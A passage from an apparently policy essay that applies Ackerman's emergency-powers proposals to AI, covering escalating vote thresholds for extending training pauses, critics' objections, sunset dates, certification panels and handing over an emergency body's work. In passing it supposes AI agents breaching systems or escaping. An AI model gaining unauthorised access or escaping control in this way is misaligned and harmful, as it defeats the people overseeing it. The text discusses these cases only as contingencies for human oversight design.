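The minority can judge the emergency only if it knows what is happening. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all of the executive's documents. Their members would nominate three candidates for each chair, and the governing party would choose one. For AI, the committees would need test results and incident logs, including those that developers consider trade secrets.

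A president might try to escape the rule by letting one emergency lapse and declaring another. Ackerman would block this by lowering the required vote only gradually. If the pause failed to win 80% in September, a new emergency would need 80% at first, then 70% after two months, 60% after four and a simple majority after six. That would have stopped some of the substitutions in the American list. But if someone stole a model's weights in October, an honest request for new powers would also need 80%. A law for AI should probably let a clearly different type of emergency start again at a simple majority, with the oversight committee deciding whether it is different.

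The escalator also assumes that the need for emergency measures usually fades. Ackerman wrote that attacks like those of September 11 would not threaten the existence of the state, and that the government mainly needed to reassure the public and prevent a second strike. But accelerating AI research might become more dangerous each month, in which case the rule would require more votes just as the case for a pause got stronger.

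One reply is that Congress could limit training permanently without an 80% vote, by passing an ordinary law that provides for hearings, appeals and a proper budget. It would have the first six months of an emergency to write one. The rule would then end the president's exceptional power without necessarily ending the restraint on developers. This assumes Congress could pass the law within months, which is optimistic.

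### The critics and their answers

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that if politicians are as prone to panic and opportunism as Ackerman says, they will not pass his proposed law to restrain them. Applied to AI, the objection is that Congress would give the president open-ended powers if a disaster had frightened it, and would otherwise see no need for a new law.

This objection is serious for a rule written during a crisis, but weaker for one written in quieter times, especially when the opposition controls Congress and expects the president to misuse his powers. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act after the scandals of the Nixon years, for example. But that example also supports Vermeule, because members then neglected the reviews the Act required of them. Ackerman's rule would at least not depend on members remembering to act, because the power would end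 if they did nothing.

Posner and Vermeule also doubt that emergencies need special rules. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, they argue that democracy is no more likely to fail in an emergency than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct its failures during one. If they are right, there is no obvious reason to let 21 senators overrule 79. Vermeule (2008) asks whether presidents receive more authority than rational legislators would grant, but they could also receive too little.

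For AI, the best reason to require wider support for later extensions is that more evidence should be available by then. In the first weeks, legislators would depend almost entirely on the executive and a few developers for their understanding of the danger, so a majority might approve the first extension on claims that nobody had checked. It is less clear that the requirement should go as high as 80%. A law that stopped at 60% would still force the president to persuade some opponents in most Congresses, and it would not let a small group end a justified pause.

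According to a critical review in The New York Review of Books, Ackerman's plan would not stop officials from claiming extraordinary powers under other laws. After an AI pause lapsed, for example, the Commerce Department could send the same developer an export letter the next morning. To prevent this, Congress would have to forbid agencies from using other powers to continue a lapsed pause on the same evidence.

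### A date or an event?

A calendar deadline is easy to apply because nobody has to agree that the danger has passed. But it is arbitrary, and the same period covers more change when the technology is advancing quickly. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. If that length doubles every four months, it would double about once during a 120-day body's life and six times during a two-year body's. Over the two years, systems would go from completing one-hour tasks to completing 64-hour tasks.

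This estimate extrapolates a trend that may not hold, and the pause itself might slow it. If doubling took seven months, the two-year increase would be about 11-fold. At either rate, a two-year body would finish its term supervising systems very different from those its founders had in mind. Its thresholds would need revision every few months, even if its closing date stayed the same.

An event-based deadline ends the body when the reason for creating it no longer exists. This works well for a breach, because engineers can check that an agent no longer has access and that other developers have searched their own systems. It works less well for stolen weights, because nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. After a theft, the emergency might reasonably end once freely available models can do everything the stolen model can, even though the world would be no safer.

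Self-accelerating research has no natural end of this kind, because new models would keep appearing. Ackerman similarly argues that a war on terrorism could go on forever because new groups keep forming, whereas a war between states ends with a surrender or a treaty that everyone can see.

The two kinds of deadline work better together. The founders could list events that end the body early and also set a date on which it ends unless the legislature votes for more time. An event should never extend the body automatically, because its staff could then keep it open by declaring that the final condition was not quite met.

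### Who would certify that the emergency is over?

The developers know most about their own systems, but they would gain if the body closed early. The body's director has the opposite incentive, because a director who closes it a month too soon may take the blame for a disaster, while keeping it open a year too long will probably bring only complaints from companies. The president has political reasons both to close it and to keep it open.

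An independent technical panel would be better placed to judge the facts. Its members would need to have access to the same tests and logs as the body and no financial interest in a developer. They should answer a narrow question, such as whether the conditions that justified the pause still exist, and publish as much of their reasoning as security allows. The founders should decide in advance what happens when members disagree, as they often would. The safest choice for liberty is that a split does not by itself extend any emergency measure.

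Legislators would then vote on whether the remaining danger justifies the power, which is not a technical question. A court could check that the panel had the evidence it was promised and that officials had followed the rules. This spreads the decision among people with different incentives but adds some delay. Rasser's time limits for his proposed agency serve part of the same purpose for shorter orders, which lapse if the agency misses a deadline.

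### What passes on and what lapses

An emergency body is easier to close if its useful work can continue elsewhere. But handing that work to a permanent agency can defeat a sunset clause if the agency also inherits the emergency powers. The founding law should therefore separate those powers from the work that may be handed over.

| What the body holds | What should happen when it closes |
|---|---|
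| Incident reports and technical findings | Pass to a permanent testing institute, such as CAISI |
| Contacts and the warning line | Pass to an agency with staff on duty day and night |
| Developers' trade secrets | Return or delete, except evidence in open cases |
| Specialist staff | Move to the permanent bodies or return to their employers, after training their successors |
| The duty to report incidents | Continue only if an ordinary law requires it |
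| Powers to order pauses and enter data centres | Lapse on the closing date |
| Penalties for earlier violations | Remain enforceable |

The last row matters because a developer might otherwise break an order and wait for the body to close. Under the U.S. National Emergencies Act, emergency powers stop when the emergency ends, but pending cases continue and people still owe any penalties they have already incurred.

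An emergency body should start handing over its incident-reporting line a few weeks before it closes, so that it and the new owner can run the line together. The Super Intelligence Force, which is due to close in February 2027, would need to name the line's future owner by January. A company that discovers an escaped agent the day after the Force closes should be able to call the same number.

An inquiry should also examine how the body used its powers. Ackerman proposes a legislative inquiry, in which the opposition holds the chair and a majority of seats, that publishes a report within a year of the emergency's end. An inquiry into an AI emergency body would need the body's official findings, its internal messages and the evidence behind each order, so the body should preserve these before its staff leave.
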